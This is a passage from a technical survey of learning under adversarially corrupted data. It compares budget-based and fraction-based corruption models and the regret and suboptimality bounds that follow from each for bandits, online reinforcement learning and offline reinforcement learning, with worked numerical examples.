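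The condition on ε is strict. For rewards between 0 and 1, a version of the theorem replaces σ₀√(6 log T) with 1, which allows ε up to 0.0061 in the two-arm example. Because the adversary chooses which rewards to corrupt, it can make the two arms look identical at ε = 0.05, so the guarantee covers about an eighth of the range in which the learner could possibly succeed. For unbounded rewards, the permitted share shrinks as T grows. This shrinkage comes from the proof, which treats every corrupted reward that survives trimming as if it were as extreme as the largest uncorrupted one. Under a weaker adversary, the bias that Mukherjee and colleagues derive for trimmed means doesn't grow with T.

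Niss and Tewari consider educational software that uses people's ratings to learn which explanation of a maths problem helps students most. Some raters answer carelessly. Niss and Tewari cite estimates that between 2% and 30% of participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, give low-quality answers. Their simulations have five options, 1,000 rounds and ratings from 0 to 10, with an average of 9 for the best option and 8 for the others. A random 5% or 10% of the ratings are false and favour the worse options.

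Without contamination, the UCB-type algorithms had lower regret than three algorithms designed to cope with adversarial rewards. As contamination increased, Tsallis-INF, the best of those three, got worse, but crUCB changed little. Allowing for contamination that wasn't there also raised crUCB's regret only slightly. The contamination levels in these experiments were roughly ten times what the theorem permits, so crUCB seems to tolerate more contamination than its guarantee covers. But each result averages only ten runs, and the false ratings follow a simple random pattern that makes little use of the adversary's knowledge.

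Another test put all the false ratings at the start of the run, which violates the cap on each arm's running share of false ratings. Every algorithm tested did badly, though Tsallis-INF recovered somewhat. Niss and Tewari left out BARBAR, which can handle such a burst in theory, because its first epoch would have lasted all 1,000 rounds.

### How many extra pulls contamination requires

Agrawal and colleagues exactly calculate the number of pulls for bell-curve rewards under Huber contamination. They start from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much evidence one sample from a distribution gives, on average, against another distribution. For two bell curves with standard deviation 1 and means Δ apart, this divergence is Δ²/2. Without contamination, an algorithm that performs well on every problem must pull a worse arm about log T/(Δ²/2) times in a long run.

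With contamination, the adversary can choose false rewards that make the two arms as similar as possible. The best choice adds high false rewards to the worse arm and low ones to the better arm, in just the places where an honest reward would distinguish them most clearly. No single reward can then be strong evidence for either arm. If D is the KL divergence that remains, the learner needs about log T/D pulls of the worse arm. D is above zero only if the gap exceeds

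Δ_min = 2Φ⁻¹(1 / (2(1 − ε))),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard bell curve lies. This is twice the unavoidable bias of a single arm, so the condition is the same as a positive effective gap. At ε = 0.01 the minimum gap is 0.025 standard deviations, at 0.1 it is 0.28, and at 0.45 it is 2.7.

For a gap of one standard deviation, the formula for D implies that contamination multiplies the required number of pulls by about 1.2 at ε = 0.01, 3.6 at ε = 0.1, and 21 at ε = 0.2. Above about ε = 0.28, no number of pulls can reveal the gap. A very large gap helps less than it would without contamination, because any reward that looks typical of the other arm could be corrupted. At ε = 0.1, D never exceeds about 1.76, however far apart the arms are.

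Their algorithm, CRIMED, comes close to this minimum in four steps:

1. It pulls every arm a fixed number of times, about 110 for T = 10,000 and ε = 0.01.
2. It computes the median of each arm's observed rewards. The arm with the highest median is the leader.
3. It gives every arm a score. The leader's score is the logarithm of its number of pulls. For any other arm, CRIMED takes the distance between the two medians and adds Δ_min, the most that contamination can have removed from the gap. It finds D for this distance, multiplies it by the arm's number of pulls n, and adds log n.
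4. It pulls the arm with the lowest score and returns to step 2.

The leader's score rises slowly as it is pulled more. Whenever that score exceeds another arm's, CRIMED tries the other arm again. CRIMED therefore pulls an arm with strong evidence against it only at a logarithmic rate.

For any ε below 1/2, the number of pulls of each worse arm approaches the lower bound of log T/D as T grows, provided that every gap exceeds Δ_min and the learner knows an upper bound on ε. At ε = 1/2 no method can work, because the adversary can make the observed rewards of two arms follow the same equal mixture of their true distributions.

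The result holds in the limit as the number of rounds T grows, and no realistic run comes close to that limit. One term that the proof treats as negligible is of order (log T)^0.99, which at a million rounds is 97% of log T. Another correction is subtracted from D in the denominator. For a gap of one standard deviation at ε = 0.1, this correction is still larger than D after a million rounds, so the bound gives no information.

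The experiments are more encouraging, although they cover only 1% contamination. They use three arms with means of 0.8, 0.9 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, over 10,000 rounds. In one setting, the false rewards are around 10 for the two worse arms and around −20 for the best, so the best arm has the lowest observed average. A version of the algorithm that uses plain averages and ignores contamination had linear regret, while CRIMED's regret was logarithmic and lower than that of an earlier robust UCB method. Drawing the false rewards from a distribution with far more extreme values made no significant difference. A variant that pulls each arm only once at the start did at least as well, which suggests that only the proof needs the long first step.

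### Gaps that contamination can hide

At ε = 1/11, contamination in the two-arm example can give the learner the same observations whichever arm is better, so the learner behaves the same way in both cases. If it pulls B an average of n times, its regret is 0.1n when A is better and 0.1 × (10,000 − n) when B is better. These two regrets add up to 1,000, so at least one of them is 500 or more.

In general, if contamination can hide a gap of Δ, no algorithm can guarantee regret below ΔT/2. For rewards of 0 or 1, the largest gap that Huber contamination can always hide is ε/(1 − ε), which gives a floor of

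εT / (2(1 − ε)).

If the adversary also chooses which rewards to falsify, it can hide a gap of up to 2ε, and the floor roughly doubles.

For normally distributed rewards, Agrawal and colleagues construct the shared distribution from two curves whose means are Δ_min apart. They cut both curves at the midpoint between the means, join the left part of the curve with the lower mean to the right part of the curve with the higher mean, and scale the result by 1 − ε. The adversary can produce this distribution from either curve by adding false rewards on one side of the midpoint. The regret is therefore at least T·Δ_min/2, or about 1.25εσT when ε is small. For ε = 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 127σ. Clipping doesn't help because none of the false rewards needs to be an outlier.

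Heavier-tailed noise increases the error that corruption can cause. Chen and colleagues note that if the learner knows only that the first k moments of the noise are well behaved, the error in a mean can be of order σε^(1 − 1/k). With k = 2, where the learner knows little more than the variance, this is σ√ε. At ε = 0.01 it is 0.1σ, about eight times the bias for Gaussian noise. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) proves that a trimmed mean achieves this order, with an error of at most a constant times σ(√ε + √(log(1/δ)/n)) from n Huber-contaminated samples. An adversary could hide a gap of order σ√ε between two arms, so regret could be of order σ√ε·T.

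Linear regret of about this size is also achievable. Niss and Tewari show that for any α between ε and 1/4, crUCB has regret of at most order

σ₀√(KT) + ασ₀T/(1 − 4α),

up to logarithms. An arm whose gap is too small for their main theorem may receive pulls throughout the run, but each of those pulls costs little.

The most harmful gap is therefore the largest one that corruption can hide. If the gap is smaller, the learner may never find the better arm, but it loses less per mistake. If the gap is larger, regret grows logarithmically. Without contamination, the most harmful gap is about √(K/T), which shrinks as the run gets longer. When a constant share of rewards is corrupted, it doesn't shrink, so the worst-case loss per round doesn't go to zero.

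When a constant share of rewards is corrupted, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret on every problem. The claim that fractions don't suit regret is accurate to that extent. But a total budget C that grows in proportion to T has the same effect, because no algorithm can guarantee regret below order C. The constant rate of corruption is the cause, whether one states the limit as a fraction or as a total budget.

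Regret remains a useful measure in both regimes. In the two-arm example with ε = 0.1, which is above 1/11, an adversary can make a learner that compares averages settle on the worse arm and lose 0.1 per round, while a learner that picks arms by coin flip loses 0.05. In the experiment with false rewards of 10 and −20, the choice of algorithm determines whether regret is linear or logarithmic. An advertiser who loses about 1% of a standard deviation per round may have little reason to care that the total is linear in T.

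### Contextual bandits and the range of rewards

Chen and colleagues also prove a regret bound for linear contextual bandits with K actions, using losses instead of rewards and η for the contamination fraction. At the start of each round, the learner sees the features of every action, which an adversary may have chosen based on the history so far. The learner picks an action, and the round is then corrupted with probability η. In an uncorrupted round, the learner sees the action's true loss, which is a weighted sum of its features plus noise of size σ. In a corrupted round, the adversary, who knows the features, the action and the history, chooses the loss the learner sees.

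They measure regret on the true losses, against the best rule for choosing actions from features. For any η below 1/2, their algorithm keeps it, with high probability, below the order of

ση√(K log(1/η))·T,

plus terms that grow more slowly than T. The noiseless losses lie between −R and R, but R appears only in the slower terms.

That matters when losses vary widely between actions but each action's loss is fairly predictable. Chen and colleagues mention robotic arms, where some actions can require far more torque than others, and tasks with catastrophic states. With four actions, R = 100, σ = 1 and η = 0.01, the leading term is about 0.04 per round. Clipping the losses to their range and converting the fraction into a budget would allow about 2 units of corruption per round, roughly fifty times as much. Earlier results for this problem depend on R even when the features are Gaussian.

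The improvement depends on the coin deciding which rounds are corrupted. If the adversary could choose them, it could target the rare informative rounds, and the dependence on R would return. A fraction therefore gives a better regret guarantee than a budget of the same average size, because the adversary doesn't control where the corruption falls.

In practice, the slower-growing terms may matter more than the leading one. Some grow as T^(11/12) or T^(5/6), only slightly slower than T. With the numbers above and ten features, one of these terms alone still exceeds 100 per round after a million rounds, ignoring constants. The theorem shows that a learner can eventually avoid the dependence on R, but it doesn't guarantee this for runs of ordinary length.

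### Reweighted least squares

The bandit algorithm predicts losses by online regression and uses a known reduction to choose actions from these predictions. Its regret is at most about √(KT·E), where E is the total squared prediction error. E is of order σ²η² log(1/η)·T, which gives the leading term above. E can't be sublinear in T, because when the features never change, prediction amounts to estimating a single mean, and contamination leaves an error of order ησ in every round.

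The learner fits the regression weights to a batch of past rounds using a method that Chen and colleagues developed for fixed datasets. The method alternates between fitting by least squares and lowering the influence of rounds that fit badly. It starts with all regression weights at zero and gives every round an influence between 0 and 1. The influences must sum to at least about 1 − η times the number of rounds. The method stops when another pass no longer reduces the error by much.

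This procedure may stop at a solution that isn't the best overall, but Chen and colleagues prove that any stopping point is accurate enough when η is below 1/3. When η is 1/3 and the corrupted data follows a different linear rule, the procedure can settle on that rule, keeping all the corrupted rounds and half of the uncorrupted ones. For η between 1/3 and 1/2, they use a more elaborate optimization method that avoids such solutions.

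In the online setting, the learner predicts with one set of weights and compares it with a robust fit to the rounds since it last changed them. If the two give similar predictions, it keeps its weights. If they differ too much, it rules out a large region of possible weights and picks new ones from the rest. The number of changes grows roughly in proportion to the number of features and only logarithmically with T, so the learner rarely incurs extra regret from a bad set of weights.

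### Why convex losses fail

Huber's loss is quadratic for small errors and linear beyond a threshold, while the absolute error is linear throughout. Chen and colleagues show with a small example that minimizing convex losses like these can leave a squared error that grows with R.

Their example has a single feature, which equals 1 in nearly all rounds and −R in the remaining share, η/(10R). The true weight is 0, so the noiseless response is always 0, and σ is 1. The adversary corrupts only rounds where the feature is 1, replacing the response with R + 1.

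With η = 0.1 and R = 1,000, one round in 100,000 is rare. Minimizing the absolute error gives a weight of about 0.13, which makes the prediction slightly wrong in the common rounds and wrong by about 126 in the rare ones. The rare rounds add 0.16 to the average squared error, ten times as much as all the others together. They barely affect the average absolute error, because an error of 126 counts only 126 times as much as an error of 1. With squared error it would count almost 16,000 times as much, but the false responses would also dominate the fit. Reweighting keeps the squared error and limits how much of the rare direction the learner can discard.

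Bandit algorithms still use Huber's loss. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) bases its estimator on this loss, so an observation's influence stops growing once its error is large relative to the noise. The counterexample doesn't rule out such methods when every important direction is well represented in the data. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, under a condition of that kind, minimizing Huber's loss achieves the optimal order of squared error, σ²η².

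## Online reinforcement learning: a limited number of corrupted episodes or a constant share

In a bandit, a false reward distorts only one observation, but in reinforcement learning, a false transition also changes what the learner sees for the rest of the episode. Suppose a delivery robot has ten steps to reach a door, and an adversary diverts it into the wrong corridor at the first step. The other nine steps may be uncorrupted, but the robot learns only about the wrong corridor from them and may lose the whole reward for the episode.

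An attacker may also control an entire episode. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that learns from its conversations, where a malicious user controls both the feedback and the direction of the chat. For both reasons, papers often count whole corrupted episodes. Below, T is the number of episodes, H the number of steps in each, S the number of states and A the number of actions.

Corrupted transitions are harder to tolerate than corrupted rewards. If transitions stay fixed, some algorithms have regret of order √T even when an adversary chooses all the rewards, so additive bounds in C follow easily. If transitions can also change arbitrarily in every episode, the best possible regret against a benchmark that may use the full history is of order √((SA)^H·T), according to *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026). With ten states, four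 actions and five steps per episode, this exceeds T until T reaches about 100 million episodes. A useful guarantee therefore has to assume a limit on how much the adversary corrupts the transitions.

### The first bounds multiply by C

*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) extended the budget model to this setting, with C as the number of corrupted episodes. Before each episode, the learner commits to a possibly random policy. The adversary sees the policy and the history but not the learner's random draws, and may replace the episode's rewards and transitions with any others. The benchmark in each episode is the best policy for that episode's actual environment, corrupted or not. With this benchmark, the adversary can force any learner to incur additional regret of order CH by rewarding only the action that the learner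 is least likely to choose.

Their algorithm extends the multi-layer race for bandits, but elimination alone explores too slowly when episodes have many steps. If each of 20 steps offers two actions and only one sequence leads to the reward, a learner that picks uniformly at random among the remaining actions finds it about once in a million episodes. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the regret of naive elimination can grow exponentially with H. Each layer therefore plans with an upper bound on the value of each action, and this bound stays high for actions the layer has rarely tried.

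The layers may also visit different states, in which case a slow layer can't correct a fast one's mistakes. To solve this, the algorithm sometimes switches from a faster layer to a slower one in the middle of an episode, so that the slower layer learns what to do in states the faster one reaches.

Ignoring logarithms and powers of H, the regret in the tabular case, where the learner treats each state separately, is at most of order

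C × min{√(SAT), G} + S²A·C + SA·C²,

where G is small when the gaps between actions are large. The factor C arises for the same reason as in the bandit race.

For larger problems, they study linear Markov decision processes (MDPs), in which d known features determine the rewards and transition probabilities. Their regret bound is of order C²√T, ignoring its dependence on d, A and H. This bound gives no information once C reaches T^(1/4), which is about 32 corrupted episodes in a million. The threshold for the tabular bound is √T, or 1,000 episodes in a million.

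### Getting to an additive C

*Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) replaces the count of corrupted episodes with two budgets. At each step, the largest change to any expected reward counts toward the reward budget Cʳ, and the largest total change to any set of next-state probabilities counts toward the transition budget Cᵖ. Raising one probability from 0.50 to 0.51 and lowering another from 0.50 to 0.49 uses 0.02 of Cᵖ, but it would add one to a count of corrupted episodes, as much as a complete takeover of the episode would.

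Their first algorithm applies BARBAR with every policy as an arm. Ten states, four actions and five steps already allow 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, policies, so the algorithm estimates the values of many policies from the same episodes. Its regret is of order

min{√T, P} + (1 + Cᵖ)(Cᵖ + Cʳ),

where P depends on the gaps between policies. If the adversary corrupts only rewards, the extra regret is just Cʳ. But the transition budget still appears squared, because enough transition corruption can prevent the estimates from finishing, and the algorithm then has to repeat the epoch. The bound therefore still breaks down when Cᵖ reaches about √T. A second algorithm handles an adversary who sees the learner's actions, with regret of order √T + (Cᵖ + Cʳ)². Both algorithms are too slow to run on problems of realistic size.

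Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, removed the square. In the tabular case, their efficient algorithm has regret of order

min{1/Δ, √T} + C,

where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best policies. It doesn't need to know C, because it runs several copies of a robust algorithm with different guesses and compares their rewards. The dependence on C matches a lower bound that Wu and colleagues had proved earlier the same year. The adversary must choose the corruption before seeing the learner's policy for the episode.

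Wei and colleagues scale rewards so that each episode's total lies between 0 and 1. They measure an episode's corruption as its length H times the largest change, over all states and actions, in the expected sum of the reward and the next state's value. In a ten-step problem, moving 0.01 of probability between two next states at every step therefore produces a corruption of at most 0.1. Doing so in all of 10,000 episodes produces a total of at most 1,000, whereas the number of corrupted episodes is 10,000.

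For S states and A actions, the gap-independent bound is of order √(SAT) + S²A + SA·C, times a power of H. The factor SA corresponds to K in the bandit bound KC. After n visits to a state-action pair, the underlying algorithm adds a margin of about C/n to its estimate for that pair, which can add regret of about C for each of the SA pairs.

*Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) proves a bound of order U + √(UC), plus a term that doesn't depend on C or the gaps, where U = H²S⁴A·log²T/Δ_min and Δ_min is the smallest gap. This has the same form as the Tsallis-INF bound for regret on corrupted rewards. With S = 10 states, A = 4 actions and H = 10 steps, H²S⁴A is already four million, so the bound is informative only for very long runs.

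### Why large state spaces are harder

In linear MDPs, Wei and colleagues prove regret of order √T + C only for an algorithm that is too slow to run. Their efficient algorithm has regret of order √((1 + C)T). With 1,000 units of corruption in a million episodes, the corruption term is 1,000 for the first algorithm and about 32,000 for the second.

They explain the difference with a linear contextual bandit that has one feature and no noise. The reward of action a is a × w, and the true weight w is 1. In the first 100 rounds, the learner chooses between the actions −1 and 1, and the adversary makes the rewards look as if w were −1. In the remaining 9,900 rounds, the rewards are uncorrupted, but the only available actions are −0.1 and 0.1.

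Least squares weights each round by the square of its action, so each early round counts 1 and each later round 0.01. It therefore takes 10,000 later rounds to outweigh the first 100. Until then the estimated weight is negative, and the learner picks −0.1, losing 0.2 each time. Its total loss after the attack is nearly 2,000, which is 2√(CT) for C = 100 corrupted rounds. Wider confidence intervals don't help, because they raise the upper bounds of both actions equally, and −0.1 still has the higher one.

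He and colleagues avoid this in linear contextual bandits by using weighted regression, which gives less influence to rounds like the first 100 here. *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits and Markov Decision Processes* (2022) extends this idea beyond linear models. It allows corruption after the learner's decision, unlike earlier work that fixed the corruption before the decision and measured it by the largest change to any action.

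### A constant share of episodes

Zhang and colleagues instead let the adversary corrupt any εT episodes. The adversary knows the true environment and the learning algorithm, and it sees each action and its true outcome before choosing any corruption. Because the goal is a good final policy, they measure that policy's suboptimality instead of regret. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, with γ below 1. A reward of 1 at every step is therefore worth 1/(1 − γ) in total, which replaces the episode length H.

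No algorithm can guarantee suboptimality below

ε / (2(1 − γ)).

The proof uses two environments with the same three states. From the start state, each action leads either to a good state that gives a reward of 1 forever or to a bad state that gives a reward of 0 forever. Suppose ε is 0.02. The second action reaches the good state with probability 0.50 in both environments. The first action reaches it with probability 0.49 in one environment and 0.51 in the other, so the best action differs between them.

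In the first environment, the adversary takes 2% of the episodes that use the first action and redirects them from the bad state to the good one. The first action then appears to reach the good state with probability 0.51 in both environments, so the learner can't tell which action is better. A wrong choice lowers the return by about 0.01 × 1/(1 − γ), which is 1 out of a possible 100 when γ is 0.99. The number of redirections needed is random, but it stays within εT in at least half of runs. The learner therefore fails with probability at least 1/4 in one of the environments.

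If the corrupted episodes were chosen at random, the same attack would need a contamination fraction of 2ε/(1 + ε), or about 3.9%, because nearly half of those episodes would have reached the good state anyway.

### Natural policy gradient

Natural policy gradient, a standard method, already tolerates this adversary if false rewards stay between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues analyse a version in which the value of each action is a weighted sum of known features. It repeats three steps:

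1. It runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and records the total reward that follows each sampled state and action.
2. It fits weights to these totals by least squares.
3. It makes actions with higher fitted values more likely.

The final policy is a random choice among the policies from all iterations. Its expected suboptimality is at most of order

W × √(Aκε / (1 − γ)³),

plus a term that more data can make as small as desired. W limits the size of the weights, and κ measures how well the training data covers the states that matter.

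The bound has √ε because corrupting a share ε of bounded data adds a squared error of order ε to the fitted values, so the typical error is of order √ε. The bound is larger when the adversary spreads its corruption evenly than when it concentrates it in one iteration. If it corrupts 1% of the episodes in each of 100 iterations, the error term is about √0.01 = 0.1 in each. If it instead corrupts the same number of episodes all in one iteration, the error term is 1 in that iteration and 0 in the others, for an average of 0.01. Later iterations collect fresh data, much as later epochs do in BARBAR.

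### Filtering unbounded rewards

Least squares fails when false rewards can be arbitrarily large. Filtered policy gradient replaces it with SEVER, a robust regression method that works as follows:

1. It fits the weights by least squares.
2. For each data point, it computes the gradient, which is the direction and strength with which that point pulls on the weights.
3. It finds the direction in which these pulls vary most, and scores each point by its squared deviation from the average pull in that direction.
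4. If the average score is too high, it removes the points with scores above a random threshold and starts again.

The squared error of the fit is now of order √ε, so the suboptimality is of order ε^(1/4) · √(Aκ(W² + σW)/(1 − γ)⁴). At ε = 0.01, ε^(1/4) is about 0.32, while √ε is 0.1. True rewards can also be unbounded here, as long as their variance is at most σ².

### The exploration assumption

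Both results assume that the learner can start episodes from states and actions that cover those the best policy would encounter. For tabular problems, κ is roughly the largest ratio of how often the best policy visits a state to how often episodes start there. If the best policy spends 10% of its time in a state that makes up 0.1% of the starting points, κ is at least 100 and the bounds are at least ten times larger than with κ = 1. The algorithms of Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues and of Wei and colleagues don't need this assumption because they explore on their own.

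Zhang and colleagues also analyse a version that explores by adding a bonus to rarely visited features. Its suboptimality is of order d²ε^(1/7) when the learner knows ε. With ten features and ε = 0.01, that is about 52, ignoring constants, so the guarantee has little practical value.

### Simulated robots

Zhang and colleagues tested filtering on six tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, in which the learner controls a robot's joints. They compared TRPO, a popular variant of natural policy gradient, with a version that filters its data. In 1% of episodes, the attack reversed the sign of every reward and multiplied it by a factor between 1 and 64. They used the factor that did the most damage to each algorithm and ran each experiment with three random seeds.

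TRPO learned well without the attack but failed completely under it on all six tasks, and a factor of 64 always did the most damage. The filtered version performed about as well as unattacked TRPO, with or without the attack. On the hardest task, a humanoid robot, TRPO still learned when the factor was 1, 2 or 4, as the theory for bounded corruption predicts. The filter detected more of the false data as the factor grew.

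When 1% of rewards are multiplied by −64, the average reward signal shrinks to 0.99 − 0.64 = 0.35 times its true size but keeps the correct sign, so TRPO's failure at that level probably comes partly from the extra noise. At a factor of −100, the average becomes slightly negative. In a separate run at this level, a simulated cheetah trained with TRPO learned to run backward, while one trained with the filtered version ran forward.

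These results are encouraging for large false rewards, but the attack did not corrupt transitions. The filter also used an upper bound on ε to decide how much data to discard, 2% by default. Subtler attacks might be harder to detect, especially if they spread false data across many directions.

### The two approaches at the same level of corruption

If the adversary corrupts a constant share ε of episodes, then C = εT. Dividing regret by T gives the average loss per episode. The table uses ε = 0.01 and a million episodes, with each episode's total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It shows only the dependence on ε and T, leaving out constants, logarithms and the size of the problem.

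| Guarantee | Order of the loss | At ε = 0.01 | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered algorithm, tabular | ε√T | 10 | adversary acts before the learner's random draws |
| Layered algorithm, linear | ε²T^(3/2) | 100,000 | the same |
| Policy elimination, tabular | 1/√T + ε²T | 100 | adversary may see actions; too slow to run |
| Additive bound, tabular | 1/√T + ε | 0.011 | adversary acts before the learner picks a policy |
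| Additive bound, linear | 1/√T + ε | 0.011 | the same; too slow to run |
| Efficient algorithm, linear | √ε | 0.1 | adversary acts before the learner picks a policy |
| Natural policy gradient | √ε | 0.1 | adversary sees actions; false rewards bounded; good starting states |
| Filtered policy gradient | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | the same, but false rewards can have any size |
| Lower bound | ε/2 | 0.005 | adversary sees actions |

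Zhang and colleagues objected in 2021 that earlier algorithms for corrupted transitions can't handle a constant share of corrupted episodes. This is true of algorithms with bounds such as C√T and C², but not of those with a bound of √T + C.

Their criticism was too broad even at the time, because they also dismissed bounds for slowly changing environments for becoming linear in T. Some linear regret is unavoidable when a constant share of episodes is corrupted. As Wei and colleagues restate it, a 2020 result by Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu gives regret of order (1 + C)^(1/4)·T^(3/4). At C = εT this is about ε^(1/4)·T, the same rate in ε as filtered policy gradient.

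The omitted factors matter for both approaches. With ten states, four actions and ten steps, a fully corrupted episode can use up to 11 units of C, and the additive bound multiplies C by SA = 40. The resulting loss of up to 440ε per episode is below the maximum of 1 only if ε is less than about 0.0023, ignoring further factors of H. The tabular bound for natural policy gradient is of order √(Aκε/(1 − γ)⁵). With γ = 0.9, four actions and κ = 1, it is below the maximum value of 10 only if ε is less than 0.00025. This limit doesn't depend on the number of states, whereas the limit for the additive bound falls to about 0.00002 with 1,000 states.

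The criticism still applies when the adversary sees the learner's actions. Chen, Du and Jamieson's tabular bound against that adversary contains a C² term, so it is uninformative when ε is constant and the run is long. Larger false rewards are less of an obstacle. Wei and colleagues note that their algorithms can clip rewards when the honest noise is sub-Gaussian, and Zhang and colleagues need the noise only to have finite variance.

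For tabular problems with an adversary who acts first, the best upper bound and the lower bound have the same dependence on ε and differ only in S, A and H. For linear MDPs, only an algorithm that is too slow to run achieves the same rate, and the efficient one achieves √ε. Against the stronger adversary of Zhang and colleagues, the upper bounds are √ε for bounded false rewards and ε^(1/4) for unbounded ones, while the lower bound is ε. They left open the best possible rate and whether an algorithm that explores by itself can avoid a loss that grows with the number of features.

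## Learning from a fixed dataset: why a share of the data is the natural measure, and what it costs

Online learners limit the damage from corruption by collecting more data. BARBAR goes back to arms that looked bad, and a learner that knows C can pull each arm until C false rewards are only a small share of its data. An offline learner can't collect more data, so if 50 of the 10,000 records in a hospital's log are false, the false share stays at 0.5%.

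Regret sums losses over a run, so it makes sense to sum corruption over the run too. But an offline learner loses nothing while someone else collects the data, and the suboptimality of the policy it returns is a loss per episode, not a total. Fifty false records can do far more harm in a log of 10,000 than in a log of a million, so their number means little without the size of the log.

### Aiming at the rarest pair

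*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies a dataset of N records, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Under its strong contamination model, an adversary may replace any εN records, including their states and actions. The environment is a linear MDP with d features. Expected rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each of H steps, so the expected total reward of an episode is at most H.

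No algorithm can guarantee suboptimality below order dHε in this model. The reason is easiest to see in a tabular problem, where d is the number of state-action pairs. Under any method of data collection, at least one pair receives no more than 1/d of the records. The adversary can replace εN of that pair's roughly N/d records, a share of dε. With 10,000 records and 100 equally sampled pairs, each pair has 100 records. At ε = 0.005, the adversary can replace 50 records, half of one pair's data.

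The proof compares two problems with the same layout. The learner moves down a tree of states to a leaf, where it can stay and collect the same reward at every remaining step. In both problems, one leaf action gives a reward of 1 with probability dε/2, or 0.25 in this example. In the second problem, another leaf action gives a reward of 1 with probability dε, or 0.5. All other actions give 0. About 50 of the 100 records for this second action show a reward of 1. With constant probability, the adversary's allowance is large enough to change them all to 0, and the data then look just like data from the first problem.

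A learner loses 0.25 per step in the first problem if it chooses the suspect action, and 0.25 per step in the second if it ignores that action. If it chooses or ignores the action with equal probability, it loses 0.125 per step in both problems. With 25 states, four actions and 20 steps, the tree has five levels and leaves 15 steps for collecting rewards. Any learner therefore loses at least about 1.9 per episode in one of the two problems, even with unlimited data.

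Many robust estimation problems have no such factor of d. It appears here because the learner must estimate d separate quantities from one pool of data, and the adversary can aim all its corruption at one of them. Once d reaches 1/ε, or 200 pairs at ε = 0.005, the adversary can replace every record of some pair. Designing the data collection in advance doesn't help if the designer doesn't know which pairs will matter. For online learning, the best lower bound Zhang and colleagues knew was of order Hε, which doesn't grow with d.

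The offline bound holds even if the adversary changes only rewards and plans its attack without seeing the dataset, as long as it knows how often each pair occurs. However, it must be able to choose which records to corrupt. If the records were picked at random, only about 0.5% of each pair's rewards would be false. But an adversary that could also relabel records, as in the clinic example, could make all 50 of its records appear to come from one pair, where they would make up a third of 150 records.

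### Robust value iteration

The algorithm that Zhang and colleagues propose, robust least-squares value iteration, works backwards from the last step of an episode. It first splits the data at random into H parts, one for each step, so that the estimates for later steps don't depend on the records it uses for the current one. At each step it then does the following:

1. It adds the reward in each record to the value it has already estimated for the next state. At the last step, that value is 0.
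2. It fits these sums with a weighted sum of the d features, using a regression method that tolerates a share ε of corrupted records.
3. If the data may not cover everything, it subtracts a penalty from each action's fitted value. The penalty, known as a pessimism bonus, is larger for actions with little data. The algorithm also clips the result to the range of possible values.
4. It picks the action with the highest remaining value and uses that value as the state's value when it moves back a step.

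With full coverage, the algorithm doesn't need the penalty. Full coverage means that every direction in the space of features has a minimum amount of data, ξ. Formally, ξ is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix. In a tabular problem it is the share of records from the rarest pair, so it can't exceed 1/d. The suboptimality due to corruption is then at most of order

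(σ + H) × H² × ε/ξ,

where σ is the size of the reward noise. More data reduce the remaining error but not this term. In the example, ξ is 0.01 and ε/ξ is 0.5, which is again the share of one pair's data that the adversary can replace.

When ξ is of order 1/d and the noise is moderate, the bound is of order H³dε. This matches the lower bound in d and ε but is larger by a factor of H². For 100 pairs and 20 steps, ignoring constants, the bound is below the largest possible loss only if ε is less than about 0.000025.

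For data with gaps, Zhang and colleagues compare the learner with any policy that the log covers reasonably well, even if it isn't the best policy. They measure coverage with the relative condition number κ. Bounds for natural policy gradient use the same kind of ratio, but with the starting points in place of the dataset. If a policy always gives one treatment and that treatment makes up 20% of the log, κ is 5, even if some other treatments never appear in the log.

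The penalty keeps the learner away from actions that look good only because there is little evidence about them. The suboptimality relative to the comparison policy is then at most of order

H²d × √(κε),

again for moderate noise and plus a term that vanishes as the dataset grows. To set the penalty, the learner needs ε or a close upper bound on it, which no algorithm can avoid without full coverage.

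### How large the penalty must be

The bound has √ε instead of ε because the penalty for a pair that makes up a share v of a tabular dataset is about H√(ε/v). Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues had used a penalty of about Hε/v in their online algorithm. If a pair has 1% of the data and ε is 0.0001, the older penalty is 0.01H and the newer one is 0.1H.

In linear problems, the older penalty can become the larger of the two when coverage is poor. Zhang and colleagues compared the penalties in a simulation with three features, a million records, ε = 0.01 and H = 1. They also computed the largest error an adversary could cause by changing rewards and next states within a bounded range. When the data covered all three features well, the older penalty was only slightly above this error, while the newer one was looser by a factor of about 1/√ε = 10, according to the formulas. As data on one feature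 became scarcer, the older penalty rose rapidly, the newer one stayed about the same, and the largest possible error remained bounded.

Neither penalty was tight over the whole range, so a better one might achieve a rate of ε under partial coverage too. The newer penalty could also help online, where the linear algorithm of Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues tolerates about 32 corrupted episodes over a million episodes. Zhang and colleagues calculate a new limit, which is about 1,000 for the same number of episodes.

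### A total budget for a dataset

A corruption budget also works offline. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023) let the adversary interfere during data collection. After the collector chooses an action, the adversary may change the reward and the next state before the collector sees them. One false transition can alter the rest of the episode, which makes it hard to tell which later records count as corrupted. Ye and colleagues apply an adapted version of Wei and colleagues' online measure to each recorded state and action, instead of counting corrupted records. The measured corruption may total at most ζ over all n episodes and H steps, with rewards scaled so that an episode's total is at most 1.

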